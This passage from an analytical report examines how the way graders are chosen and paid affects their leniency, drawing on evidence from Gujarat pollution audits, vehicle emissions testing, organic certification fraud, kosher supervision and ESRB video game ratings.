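### Which of the reforms mattered

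Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue, plausibly, that the reforms needed one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks. Without random assignment, factories would still rehire auditors known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do the work if the fee did not cover laboratory tests.

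Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. This suggests that rewarding accuracy helps even when auditors are already independent of the factory and subject to checks.

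However, the researchers did not randomly withhold accuracy pay from any factories under the new system. They also redistributed the work among audit firms at the start of the second year and used the first year's readings to show auditors how the scoring worked. The new auditors or the feedback could explain part of the jump.

Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check reported more accurately at other factories, even though those factories still chose and paid them. This suggests that checking can improve accuracy, though the researchers call the evidence tentative.

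A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian towns must have outside auditors review their accounts, and mayors used to choose them. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which began in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had already switched with towns still waiting. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax.

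The effect was stronger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, which suggests that the mayor's power to rehire had made auditors lenient. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports, so this is only indirect evidence about the auditors' honesty. The random draw also brought in thousands of new auditors and nearly ended reappointments, so the reform changed more than how auditors were chosen. In 2019 large towns persuaded the government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

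### Vehicle tests and the number of rivals

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a price the state fixes, so they can compete by passing more cars but not by charging less. A car owner may spend over $2,000 a year on service and repairs, and owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage for the next year's test.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The pass rate averaged 93%, and each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The association seemed to be about three times as large for the first nearby competitor as for the average additional one.

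Garages did not choose their locations at random, and cars in crowded areas might simply be in better condition. Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and then looked for signs of cheating:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours.
- A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets its self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars, which were easier to pass dishonestly, but had almost no effect on the newer ones.
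- New stations, which needed to attract customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

Together these patterns make cheating the most likely explanation. The effect of competition persisted even though the state regularly inspected the stations. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 inspections, including at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences.

Cheating appears to have been common, even though an extra rival had only a small effect. According to earlier research that Bennett and colleagues cite, garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. In Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately after a state tightened its standards. An extra garage may make little difference when drivers already have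 plenty of lenient ones to choose from.

Evidence from Chile supports this explanation. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied over 15 million inspections of older vehicles in markets where the government decides how many firms may operate. When a new firm entered, the pass rate for emissions tests at existing firms rose from 90% to about 95%, which cut the share of cars they rejected by about half. The rise was largest where a single firm had been the only one in the market. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect.

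Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened. Firms knew about the new competitor a year in advance, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that they were building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution also rose by about 20% in markets with a new competitor. Some of that increase may be due to traffic growth, because the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing. But traffic growth cannot explain the higher pass rates, since the researchers compared the same vehicles before and after.

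Drivers paid for their tests both before and after the new firm arrived, so payment by the customer cannot explain the change. The firm's arrival gave drivers another place to go. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single firm, or assigning drivers to stations and charging them to switch. A second rater helped in insurance, where readers could compare two opinions, but a driver usually needs only one pass, and nobody compares it with another station's result.

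### Returning inspectors and factories that pay

Clothing, electronics and toy brands hire auditors to check suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar problems. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

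Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories could not affect the results. The audits reported an average of 6.5 violations each.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
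|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| One more training course for the best-trained auditor | About 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Unannounced visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

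Financial pressure cannot explain all these differences. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, but may also look only for the problems found last time. Short and colleagues suggest that female auditors may search more thoroughly or follow the rules more strictly, and that workers in these factories, who are mostly women, may speak more openly to them. Badly trained inspectors could also grade leniently, even in a scheme with no conflicts of interest.

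The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent certain auditors to better or worse factories. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested they did not base this on a factory's record. Still, payment was not randomly assigned. No one repeated the inspections either, so a higher count may sometimes reflect a fussier auditor rather than a more accurate one.

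The 8% difference is also much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat. The two studies used different measures, but the gap may be partly due to who controlled the audit. In Gujarat, the factory paid the auditor and could replace it, whereas in the supply-chain audits the brand usually decided which factories to audit, even when the supplier paid.

### How far the results carry over

Gujarat's regulator adopted much of what the experiment tested. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors began across the scheme in January 2015. India's national environmental audit rules, issued in August 2025, also require random assignment and bar auditors with links to the company, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's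 *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the national rules do not address conflicts of interest caused by the method of payment and leave fees to possible later guidelines. A company that cannot choose its auditor might still pressure it by delaying payment.

Governments have copied the reform, which suggests that it is practical but does not show that auditors kept reporting accurately after the researchers left. Duflo and colleagues followed the auditors for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The central pool also relied on money raised for the study. A permanent scheme would need another source of funding, and if it charged the graded firms, they might demand a say in how it was run.

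Pollution is also unusually easy to check. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet within days and compare the result with a legal limit that the auditor did not set. Paying raters for accuracy would be hard in film or credit rating, where nobody could promptly measure accuracy to calculate the bonus.

Random assignment may also have a bigger downside where graders need to know the firm well. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, since learning a client's books takes time. In Italy, the benefits of random assignment grew with the auditors' expertise, and Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping useful knowledge. The supply-chain results suggest a compromise in which the auditing company stays the same but the individual inspectors change.

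The Gujarat regulator could penalize factories. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of those that filed audits. It could also close a factory for not filing one, though about three in ten filed nothing in a given year. A voluntary industry scheme could copy the random assignment and the back-checks, but a firm that expected a bad grade could leave the scheme.

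## Organic certification and who oversees the graders

Organic farms in the United States choose and pay the certifiers that grade them, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The main safeguard is inspection of the certifiers by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). These inspections have found poor procedures at many certifiers, but they did not stop two large frauds in which grain sellers deceived their certifiers.

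### How the chain works

Under the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, a certifier reviews the farm's written plan, sends an inspector every year and decides whether the farm gets or keeps its certificate. USDA accredits the certifiers and audits them. If a certifier breaks the rules, USDA sends a written notice with a deadline for correcting the fault, and it can suspend or revoke the certifier's accreditation if the certifier does not comply.

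When someone complains about a certified farm, USDA usually passes the complaint to the farm's own certifier to investigate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025). The certifier already knows the farm and has its records, but it has to investigate a paying client, possibly for a violation its own inspector missed.

### What accreditation catches and what it misses

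USDA's audit of Organic Certifiers, a for-profit company in California with 1,155 clients, shows what accreditation can catch. Three auditors spent five days on it in March 2022, reading files, interviewing staff and watching inspections of three clients. USDA's *Audit & Corrective Action Report* (2024) lists several faults that count as lenient grading by the definition used here, because the company had skipped required checks:

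- Quantities: inspectors often left the mass balance incomplete. This check compares the amount of organic product a business grew or bought with the amount it sold.
- Pesticides: in several cases the company had evidence that a client or a client's supplier might have used banned substances, but did not investigate the source.
- Surprise visits: some inspectors gave farms more than the permitted four hours' notice of "unannounced" inspections.

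Earlier accreditation reviews had found the first two problems, but correcting them took years. In 2019 USDA asked the company to investigate residues on a client's product. The company did not tell the client that the product could no longer be sold as organic, and it did not check the farm that grew the crop, although that farm was also its client. After the 2022 audit it introduced new forms, training and a complaints manager. The department accepted these changes but would not verify that they worked until the next audit.

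An audit of this kind is much less likely to expose a farmer who lies. A farm with 500 organic acres that each yield 120 bushels of corn can honestly sell about 60,000 bushels. If its books show sales of 200,000, a mass balance should reveal the fraud. But a farmer who keeps a second set of books can show the inspector only 60,000 bushels of sales. The certifier's file will then look complete, and a USDA auditor who reads it will find nothing wrong.

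Laboratory tests help only a little in detecting false organic claims. They can identify genetically modified grain, but a dishonest seller can use conventional grain that is not genetically modified. Pesticide residues may wash away before an inspector takes a sample, and synthetic fertiliser may leave no obvious trace in the crop.

### The audit record

USDA began its first round of five-year audits with certifiers it had accredited in 2002. In September 2008, The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Did USDA audits on organic certifiers find fraud or simple mistakes?* counted 14 certifiers that had their accreditation renewed and 14 that first had to correct faults and pass a second audit within a year. Other press accounts put the second group at 15 out of 30. Another 20 American certifiers were still waiting for a decision, so the share that had to correct faults was about half of the decided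 cases only.

The Organic Consumers Association, an advocacy group, took the results as an admission that organic fraud was increasing. Jim Riddle, a former chair of the board that advises USDA on organic standards, thought the department had published misleading results from unfinished audits. He said it was very rare for a certifier to have every detail in order.

The audits found different kinds of fault. Hawaii Organic Farmers had not verified a client's ingredients or labels, which was a serious lapse. But two certifiers were faulted for demanding more of farmers than the rules required, the opposite of leniency, and others had failed to give clients an estimate of their costs. The audits could not show that fraud was increasing, because there was no earlier round to compare them with.

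In 2022 USDA oversaw 75 certifiers. It audited 36 in person and carried out five more audits remotely. In 2023 it audited 42 in person. One certifier gave up its accreditation in 2022 and two did so in 2023.

Removing a certifier that resists can take much longer. USDA proposed suspending the Texas Department of Agriculture's organic programme in February 2022 and rejected its appeal that August, but the formal hearing did not take place until early 2024. USDA's *Oversight Update* explains that a certifier keeps its accreditation in the meantime and may continue certifying. If it loses, its clients have 60 days to apply to another certifier and must pay for the new certification, although a federal programme refunds part of the cost. A suspension therefore hurts farms that have done nothing wrong, which gives USDA some reason to negotiate a correction instead.

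The department has sometimes gone further and suspended a certifier's accreditation. In July 2017 its auditors found problems at the Turkish office of Control Union, a Dutch certifier. When they returned in late 2018, they found "a continued lack of knowledge" of the organic rules, according to USDA's *Notice of Suspension of Accreditation* (2019). Organic-market.info's *USA suspends Control Union of Turkish Office* (2019) reported that the suspension lasted about a year and affected nearly 200 businesses in countries from Greece to Kazakhstan.

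Certified businesses lose their status far more often than certifiers do. Nearly 1,000 businesses had their certification suspended or revoked in 2022. The published total does not separate fraud from lesser violations, so it is a poor measure of how common cheating is. Businesses and certifiers can appeal. Of the 83 appeals that USDA closed in 2023, 49 ended in a settlement, 14 in a decision against the party that appealed, and 20 in dismissal, mostly because they were late or did not concern an appealable decision.

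Complaint totals are even weaker evidence about certifiers. USDA received 732 complaints and inquiries in 2023 and 755 complaints in 2025, according to its industry bulletin, *Organic Insider*. But at the end of 2023, 69% of open cases concerned businesses that claimed to be organic without any certificate, and only 12% concerned fraud.

More useful evidence comes from cases in which USDA checked the product as well as the paperwork. After tests found banned substances on organic sweet potatoes bound for export, the department traced them to a small group of packers in the south-eastern United States. Some had used prohibited chemicals on equipment or in storage areas used for both organic and ordinary potatoes. Routine certification had missed the problem, and at least one certifier had not adequately verified the packers' precautions. In June 2023 USDA ordered all certifiers to make unannounced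 inspections of organic sweet potato handlers.

### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, ran the largest known organic fraud in the United States. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90% of it falsely labelled organic, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, 2019). The sales came to at least $142 million. In 2016 his corn sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn grown in the country, and his soybean sales equalled about 8% of the organic soybeans.

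Constant told customers that the grain came from his certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. In fact he bought much of it from other growers, mixed ordinary grain with organic grain, and sold crops from certified fields that had received banned chemicals. Three Nebraska farmers, who together received more than $10 million from him, admitted supplying grain that they knew he was selling as organic. Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2019 a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison.

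A competitor exposed the fraud. A federal prosecutor said somebody in the organic market had noticed Constant selling too much grain too cheaply, according to the Associated Press' *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), which draws on a Kansas City Star investigation. Constant did not have access to enough organic land to have grown it all.

Quality Assurance International (QAI), one of the largest certifiers in the industry, certified Constant for more than a decade. QAI said that a "highly-organized and sophisticated enterprise" had deceived its inspectors, but neither the company nor the government has explained exactly how. False paperwork clearly played some part, because one of Constant's associates, Steven Whiteside, later pleaded guilty to falsely signing documents connected with the scheme, according to *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty* (U.S.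 Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri).

The structure of the market also helped Constant. He made many of his sales through his own brokerage in Iowa, when the rules let brokers trade organic grain without being certified. An inspector who looked only at the farm's books might never have seen the full volume of his sales.

Testing was also rare. In 2010 USDA's inspector general reviewed four certifiers responsible for about 5,000 farms and businesses and found that none was testing for residues.

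An early warning came in 2007, when a customer of Nevada Soy Products rejected soybeans supplied by Constant because they were genetically modified. Nevada's agriculture department, which certified Nevada Soy Products, complained to USDA, but the complaint had no result, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. Constant denied wrongdoing.

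Around the same time, QAI sent a friend of Constant's, Maryann Kohl, to inspect his farms. She had travelled to Britain with him on a trade mission. Kohl says that she found nothing wrong and that their friendship did not make her lenient. There is no evidence against her account. Still, a certifier that wants people to believe its findings should avoid sending inspectors to farms their friends run.

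It is hard to say whether QAI graded leniently, because nobody has disclosed whether its inspectors skipped a required check. Either way, the competitor knew how much grain Constant was selling across the whole market, information that QAI apparently lacked or did not use.

Commercial certifiers' dependence on fees cannot explain every failure of this kind. Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer, hid his use of banned treated seed from the state's own certification programme, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*. He received 33 months in prison.

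### The soybeans that became organic at sea

In the other large fraud, sellers passed off ordinary grain as organic on its way to the United States. On 12 November 2016 the ship Four Diamond arrived there with 16,250 metric tons of soybeans that had travelled from Ukraine through Turkey. The soybeans had been fumigated in Ukraine with aluminium phosphide, which organic rules prohibit, but the sellers marketed them as organic, according to USDA's *Combined Notice of Noncompliance and Revocation* (2017).

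*Organic Import Fraud* (Clayton, 2017) reported that ordinary soybeans cost $8.68 a bushel in June 2017, while organic ones cost $17 to $18. At those prices, a false organic label would have added about $5 million to this one cargo's value.

The certified Turkish exporter Beyaz Agro, Hakan Organics of Dubai, and Agropex of Virginia handled the soybeans. Beyaz also gave a certifier false information about another batch, from Russia. The certifier approved that shipment without identifying the beans as organic, but they reached California with papers that called them organic. Investigators found that someone had altered the certification documents. To prevent this, the certifier would have needed to check the papers again on arrival, since inspecting Beyaz's warehouse more carefully would not have helped. But American importers and brokers did not need a certifier at the time.

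The Washington Post drew wide attention to organic fraud in May 2017 by tracing three shipments of supposedly organic grain. *Will the USDA Finally Address the Growing Organic Fraud Problem* (2020), from the trade newsletter Organic Insider (not the USDA bulletin of the same name), argues that the Post's reporting forced USDA to act after officials had ignored years of warnings from farmers and the Cornucopia Institute, an advocacy group.

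USDA was already investigating before the Post's article appeared. It had received complaints about the exporters, and its notice to Beyaz is dated 28 April. The publicity may have hastened the final revocation on 1 June. USDA said that it needed "clear, compelling, and legally-defensible evidence" against a particular party before it could act. That explains some delay, but the soybeans had been in the country for more than five months by the time of the notice.

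Much later, in January 2023, prosecutors unsealed a criminal indictment accusing two Hakan companies and three people of conspiracy, smuggling and wire fraud between November 2015 and May 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Hakan Adro DMCC, et al.*

The department's inspector general also found wider weaknesses. That September, *USDA audit finds National Organic Program had few controls to monitor imports* (Clayton, 2017) reported that some imported products had no paper trail to prove they were organic.

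### The 2024 rule

Both frauds took advantage of the gaps between certifiers, each of which saw only part of the supply chain. Congress responded in 2018 by ordering new regulations. USDA published the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in January 2023, and businesses had to comply by 19 March 2024. It made four main changes:

- Import certificates: every organic shipment needs an electronic certificate recording its origin, type and quantity.
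- Fewer exemptions: most importers, brokers and traders now need their own certificates.
- Traceability: inspectors must carry out mass balances and trace products back through the supply chain, and businesses must have a plan for preventing fraud.
- Unannounced inspections: certifiers must make surprise visits to at least 5% of their clients each year. USDA had previously only recommended these visits.

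The old exemptions had left a large gap in certification. In 2023 USDA contacted more than 110 possibly uncertified importers that had together brought in over $500 million of organic products within a year. It gave companies a grace period, which ended in September 2024, according to Purdy (2025), in *National Organic Standards Board Spring 2025 Meeting*.

The new data have led to some enforcement. USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) reports that irregularities in import certificates prompted the agency to investigate two companies importing food and plant extracts from China. Both had sold products as organic without the required certificates. One could not prove that its goods were organic, and the investigation led to the suspension of its supplier. In a separate case, officials at the port of Long Beach blocked two shipments totaling more than 21 tons of pea protein. One shipment lacked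 a valid certificate and a certified importer, and the other tested positive for a banned substance.

These cases show that the rule can expose violations, but nobody has measured whether fraud has become less common. More seizures could mean more fraud or better detection. The rule has also had practical problems. The Congressional Research Service reports that some businesses faced waiting lists for certification, and that USDA struggled with the volume of import certificates and sometimes could not trace products that had passed through several countries.

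Sellers may also move to new routes. In November 2024, USDA warned certifiers about possibly fraudulent soybeans from five West African countries and ordered stricter checks. One grain supplier predicted that the warning would not stop the fraud (Roseboro, 2024, *USDA warns certifiers about fraudulent organic soybeans and soymeal from West Africa*). USDA had tested soy from Benin and Ethiopia the year before and found no residues, but a clean test cannot prove that a crop is organic.

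The rule also accepts weaker inspection for groups of small farmers, mostly in poorer countries. Each group can share a certificate and inspect its own members, while the certifier visits only a sample, with a minimum of 45 farms for a group of 1,000. Pratum Farm's *Complaint for Relief Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2023) argues that the 1990 law requires a certifier to inspect every farm every year. Many of these farmers might not be able to afford individual inspections, but a farm that pays for its own annual inspection has reason to object when a competitor can avoid one.

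### Are the overseers too close to the certifiers?

The Cornucopia Institute argues that better rules will not help much if USDA is too friendly with the certifiers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Kastel accuses large certifiers, USDA and industry lobbyists of working together. Miles McEvoy, who then ran USDA's organic programme, had been a certifier, and Kastel says McEvoy coached certifiers on damage control after the import scandal. CCOF, the largest certifier, said it "represented" its nearly 3,000 members, and it was among the largest donors to the Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobby group.

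USDA describes its relationship with certifiers as a partnership that the law created. Certifiers hold the farm records and do most of the inspections, so the department needs their cooperation. In 2017 it pointed out that certifiers had suspended or revoked the certification of more than 900 businesses in five years. McEvoy's record also counts against the idea that he simply protected his former colleagues. He announced stricter enforcement in 2009, and USDA made regular residue testing compulsory in 2012.

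Some of Kastel's examples concern the standard more than the grading. He objects to CCOF certifying berries grown in containers because he believes the law requires organic crops to grow in soil. USDA allowed the practice, and a federal appeals court upheld its position in 2022. A certifier that follows the department's interpretation is not grading leniently, even if industry lobbying helped shape that interpretation. Kastel also praises several smaller certifiers whose clients pay them in the same way, which suggests he does not think payment alone makes a certifier lenient.

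His concern about independence is still reasonable. The 1990 law called for a panel of outside experts to review how USDA accredits certifiers, but in 2008 Riddle and the Organic Consumers Association were still asking the department to set one up. Foreign governments now do some of this reviewing. South Korea and the European Union both reviewed the American programme in 2023, and they have an interest in strict grading because they accept its products as organic.

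### Kosher certification without a government overseer

Kosher food is a useful comparison because its private certification agencies became reliable without government accreditation. Timothy Lytton, a law professor, tells this history in *Kosher* (2013). In the early twentieth century, by some estimates, around half of the meat sold as kosher in New York did not meet Jewish dietary law. Butchers and slaughterhouses often paid their supervisors directly, and rabbis competed for the work. When Lytton wrote, more than 300 private agencies certified kosher food in the United States, and he considered the system a model of private regulation.

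Food companies still choose and pay the agency, so Lytton gives more weight to other features in explaining the improvement. The large agencies employ the inspectors, so a factory cannot simply dismiss one it dislikes. Each agency puts its own symbol on the package and can lose business if the symbol becomes associated with mistakes. A small group of very observant customers reads labels closely and reports errors. Many inspectors also regard the work as a religious duty.

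Agencies also watch one another. A biscuit factory certified by one agency may use flour, oil and flavourings certified by three others, and a mistake by any of them would make the biscuits non-kosher. The first agency therefore has good reason to check that the others are careful, and it can refuse ingredients certified by those it does not trust.

There are reasons to doubt the system's reliability. Non-kosher meat can look and taste the same as kosher meat, so a lack of scandals might only mean that nobody has noticed the fraud. Lytton relies heavily on history and interviews, and no one has repeated a large random sample of kosher inspections, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Scandals also still happen, as in 2013, when a private investigator filmed a Los Angeles butcher bringing in unsupervised meat while the inspector was away. New York also enforced a kosher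 fraud law for most of the twentieth century, so the system has not always operated without government involvement.

The religious commitment would be hard to reproduce in most industries. Organic food has devoted customers too, but they cannot easily tell when a certifier has made a mistake. Mutual checking might be easier to copy, yet American organic rules discourage it. A certifier must accept the decisions of every other accredited certifier, so it cannot refuse an ingredient just because it distrusts the certifier that approved it. The requirement makes trade easier and prevents certifiers from shutting out smaller rivals, but it leaves USDA to identify weak certifiers.

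## Video game ratings and who can punish a false label

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) can punish a publisher that misleads it, although no public authority accredits the board as USDA accredits organic certifiers. In one famous case, it forced a bestselling game out of shops. Its powers work best on boxed games, because their publishers need console makers and shops to reach buyers. In app stores, where there are far more games and few checks, missing labels have been common.

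### How a boxed game gets its label

In 1993 and 1994 US senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to create a federal rating commission if the industry did not rate its own products. The industry's trade association founded the ESRB in 1994. In GamesBeat's *Bad news for underage buyers*, a journalist who covered games at the time recalls that the industry was very close to government regulation. The ratings also helped publishers, because a credible adult label let them make violent games without pretending that every game was for children.

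Vance (2006) described the procedure in *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance Before the U.S. Senate Committee*. Publishers often send scripts and song lyrics along with the questionnaire and video. The board's staff check that the submission is complete and may play an unfinished version of the game. The raters then work separately. They suggest an age category and content descriptors, the short phrases on the back of the box that explain the rating, for each scene and for the whole game. They consider how realistic the violence is, how much control the player has and whether the game rewards it. If they do not reach a majority, the board holds more sessions.

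In 2006, video game raters worked part-time, for at most one session of two to three hours a week, so they had less opportunity than film raters to get used to violence.

A publisher that dislikes its rating can change the game and resubmit it, or appeal to a panel of publishers, retailers and other professionals. Unlike the film board, the ESRB has a routine way to correct a rating that is too mild. Its testers play a selection of games after release, some chosen at random and others deliberately. If they find undisclosed content that would have changed the label, the ESRB can make the publisher withdraw its advertising, put new stickers on the boxes or recall the game. It can also fine the publisher or stop rating its games.

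Publishers accept these powers by contract when they apply for a rating. A publisher that left the scheme would lose most of its market, because console makers require a rating and most American retailers in 2006 refused to stock unrated games. Browser makers have similar power over the companies that issue website certificates.

### The Hot Coffee case

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, from Rockstar Games, was one of the two top-selling games of 2004, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Video games more vulgar than label*. The ESRB had rated it Mature, for ages 17 and up. In summer 2005, a hacker released a modification called "Hot Coffee" that let players reach a sexually explicit scene. Rockstar had made the scene inaccessible in normal play but left it in the game's code, and the board confirmed that Rockstar had not disclosed the scene.

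The board revoked the Mature rating and replaced it with Adults Only, for ages 18 and up. This raised the minimum age by only a year, but large American chains generally refuse to stock Adults Only games. Rockstar had to tell shops to stop selling the game until they had either put the new rating on their copies or exchanged them for a version without the scene. That version could keep the Mature rating. Rockstar also agreed to release a patch that disabled the modification on PCs. Vance told the Senate that the case had caused "a major loss of sales and a drop in shareholder value". The board took 30 days to investigate, act and change its rules.

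The case is good evidence that a body founded by the industry can seriously hurt one of the industry's most successful companies. But the board was under strong pressure to be strict, because politicians and campaigners had taken up the case and a mild response could have brought the whole industry closer to regulation. Without that outside pressure, the board might have been more lenient.

A hacker exposed the scene months after the game first went on sale. The board's testers had missed it, and Vance said that no rating system could have found it before release. She was probably right, since raters cannot see a scene that normal play never reaches. By the definition used here, the original Mature rating was mistaken but not lenient, unless the raters had skipped a required check.

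From July 2005 the board required publishers to disclose any relevant content left in a game's code, even if players could not normally reach it. After a later review of its enforcement system, the board added a fine of up to $1 million for "egregious" failures to disclose. Rockstar's punishment therefore came mainly from lost sales, which could cost the publisher of a bestseller far more than the maximum fine.

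### What shops sold to children

Between 2000 and 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tested how well sellers enforced the industry's ratings. It published the last results in 2013. The FTC sent children aged 13 to 16, without a parent, to buy Mature-rated games, tickets to R-rated films and music with a warning about explicit content. The table shows the percentage who succeeded.

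| Test | Mature-rated games | R-rated film tickets | Music with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 83% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | about 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 47% |

The figures up to 2006 come from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress. The 2008 music figure combines the FTC's results for each chain.

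These tests seem to be a reliable measure of how well shops obeyed the ratings, because a critic of the industry got similar results. In 2010 the Parents Television Council, a campaign group, sent children aged 12 to 16 on 109 shopping trips, and 19% of the shops were willing to sell them a Mature-rated game, according to Graft (2010), in *Parents TV Council Criticizes 'Abysmal' ESRB Retail Compliance*. The tests don't measure whether the ratings themselves were accurate.

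In 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy a Mature-rated game, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried. General improvements in checking age therefore cannot explain why games did so much better than films and music. The ESRB's work with retailers may be part of the reason. In November 2005 it set up a council with chains including Walmart, Best Buy and Target. The ESRB and the council also ran their own undercover tests, according to *Statement By ESRB President Patricia Vance* (Vance, 2013). But sales to children had been falling since 2000, so the council cannot explain the whole decline.

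### What the labels left out

Haninger and Thompson (2004), in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, tested accuracy more directly. They randomly sampled 81 of the 396 Teen-rated games released for the major consoles by April 2001, played each for at least an hour, and compared what they saw with the descriptors on the box.

The labels were good at warning of violence, with matching descriptors in 77 games. They were much worse for alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, which appeared in twelve games but had a matching descriptor in only one. In total, 39 games (48%) contained something that could have justified a descriptor they did not have. An hour of play was too short to find everything, since seven games had descriptors for content the researchers never saw.

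Thompson and other colleagues repeated the exercise with a random quarter of the 147 Mature-rated console games then on sale (Harvard University, 2006). HealthDay's *Video Games Labels May Omit Some Violent Content* reported that 81% of the sampled games had unlabelled content.

The ESRB objected that descriptors were never meant to list everything in a game. In *Statement by ESRB President Patricia E. Vance* (Vance, 2006), the board argued that its raters consider context, while the researchers had used their own criteria. It also pointed out that a Mature rating already warns of strong language and sexual content. This is a good answer for many of the Mature games, because a parent who sees that rating should expect swearing even if the box does not mention it. It is less convincing for Teen games, where a parent may take a missing drug descriptor to mean the game has no drugs.

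Neither study showed that the age ratings were too mild. A missing descriptor could mean that the publisher concealed content or that the raters saw it and thought it too minor to mention. Only concealment would give the board a reason to punish the publisher.

The board's main evidence for the age ratings was a survey it commissioned. Parents watched clips and considered 82% of the ratings "about right" and 5% too strict, so at most 13% seemed too lenient to them. But the parents could not judge anything the clips left out, and the interviewers showed them the official rating before asking about it.

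### Loot boxes as a test of accuracy

Loot boxes are purchases whose contents a player learns only after paying, such as a pack of random footballers or a chance to win a rare character. Critics compare them to gambling. Whether a game sells them is mostly a question of fact, so it is easier to prove that a label is missing than that an age rating is too mild.

In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI (Pan European Game Information), announced almost identical labels for games with loot boxes. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) examined 66 games that both boards had rated and at least one had labelled. Only 26 of them (39%) had labels from both boards.

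Thirty of the 40 disagreements involved games first rated before the label existed. PEGI invited publishers twice a year to add the label to such games, while the ESRB did not apply it retrospectively. Another five involved games that had no loot boxes, probably had none, or sold them only in some regions. Xiao considered the remaining five to be real failures, four by the ESRB and one by PEGI. Excluding the other 35 disagreements, the boards agreed on 26 of 31 games, or 84%. The true error rate may be higher, because the sample would not include games that both boards missed.

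The ESRB accepted blame for only one of its four failures. The other three involved older games. Their publishers had submitted new editions, add-ons or versions for other consoles, and the board had copied its earlier decisions. PEGI admitted a similar mistake and promised to change its procedure, but the ESRB refused to do so.

The failure that the ESRB admitted involved *Genshin Impact*, one of the highest-grossing games in the world. Loot boxes, in which players pay for a chance to get new characters, are central to the game. Its publisher, miHoYo, had not disclosed them, and the game went without the label for more than two years. The ESRB told Xiao that its tests after release had focused largely on content that could change an age rating or a descriptor. Loot boxes affected neither, so publishers who left out the label ran little risk of being caught.

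The ESRB also said it had never received a complaint about an inaccurate loot-box label. A game publisher loses little when a rival's label is missing, unlike an organic farmer with a dishonest competitor. A publisher that sells loot boxes itself may also not want closer checks.

### Why app stores are harder to police

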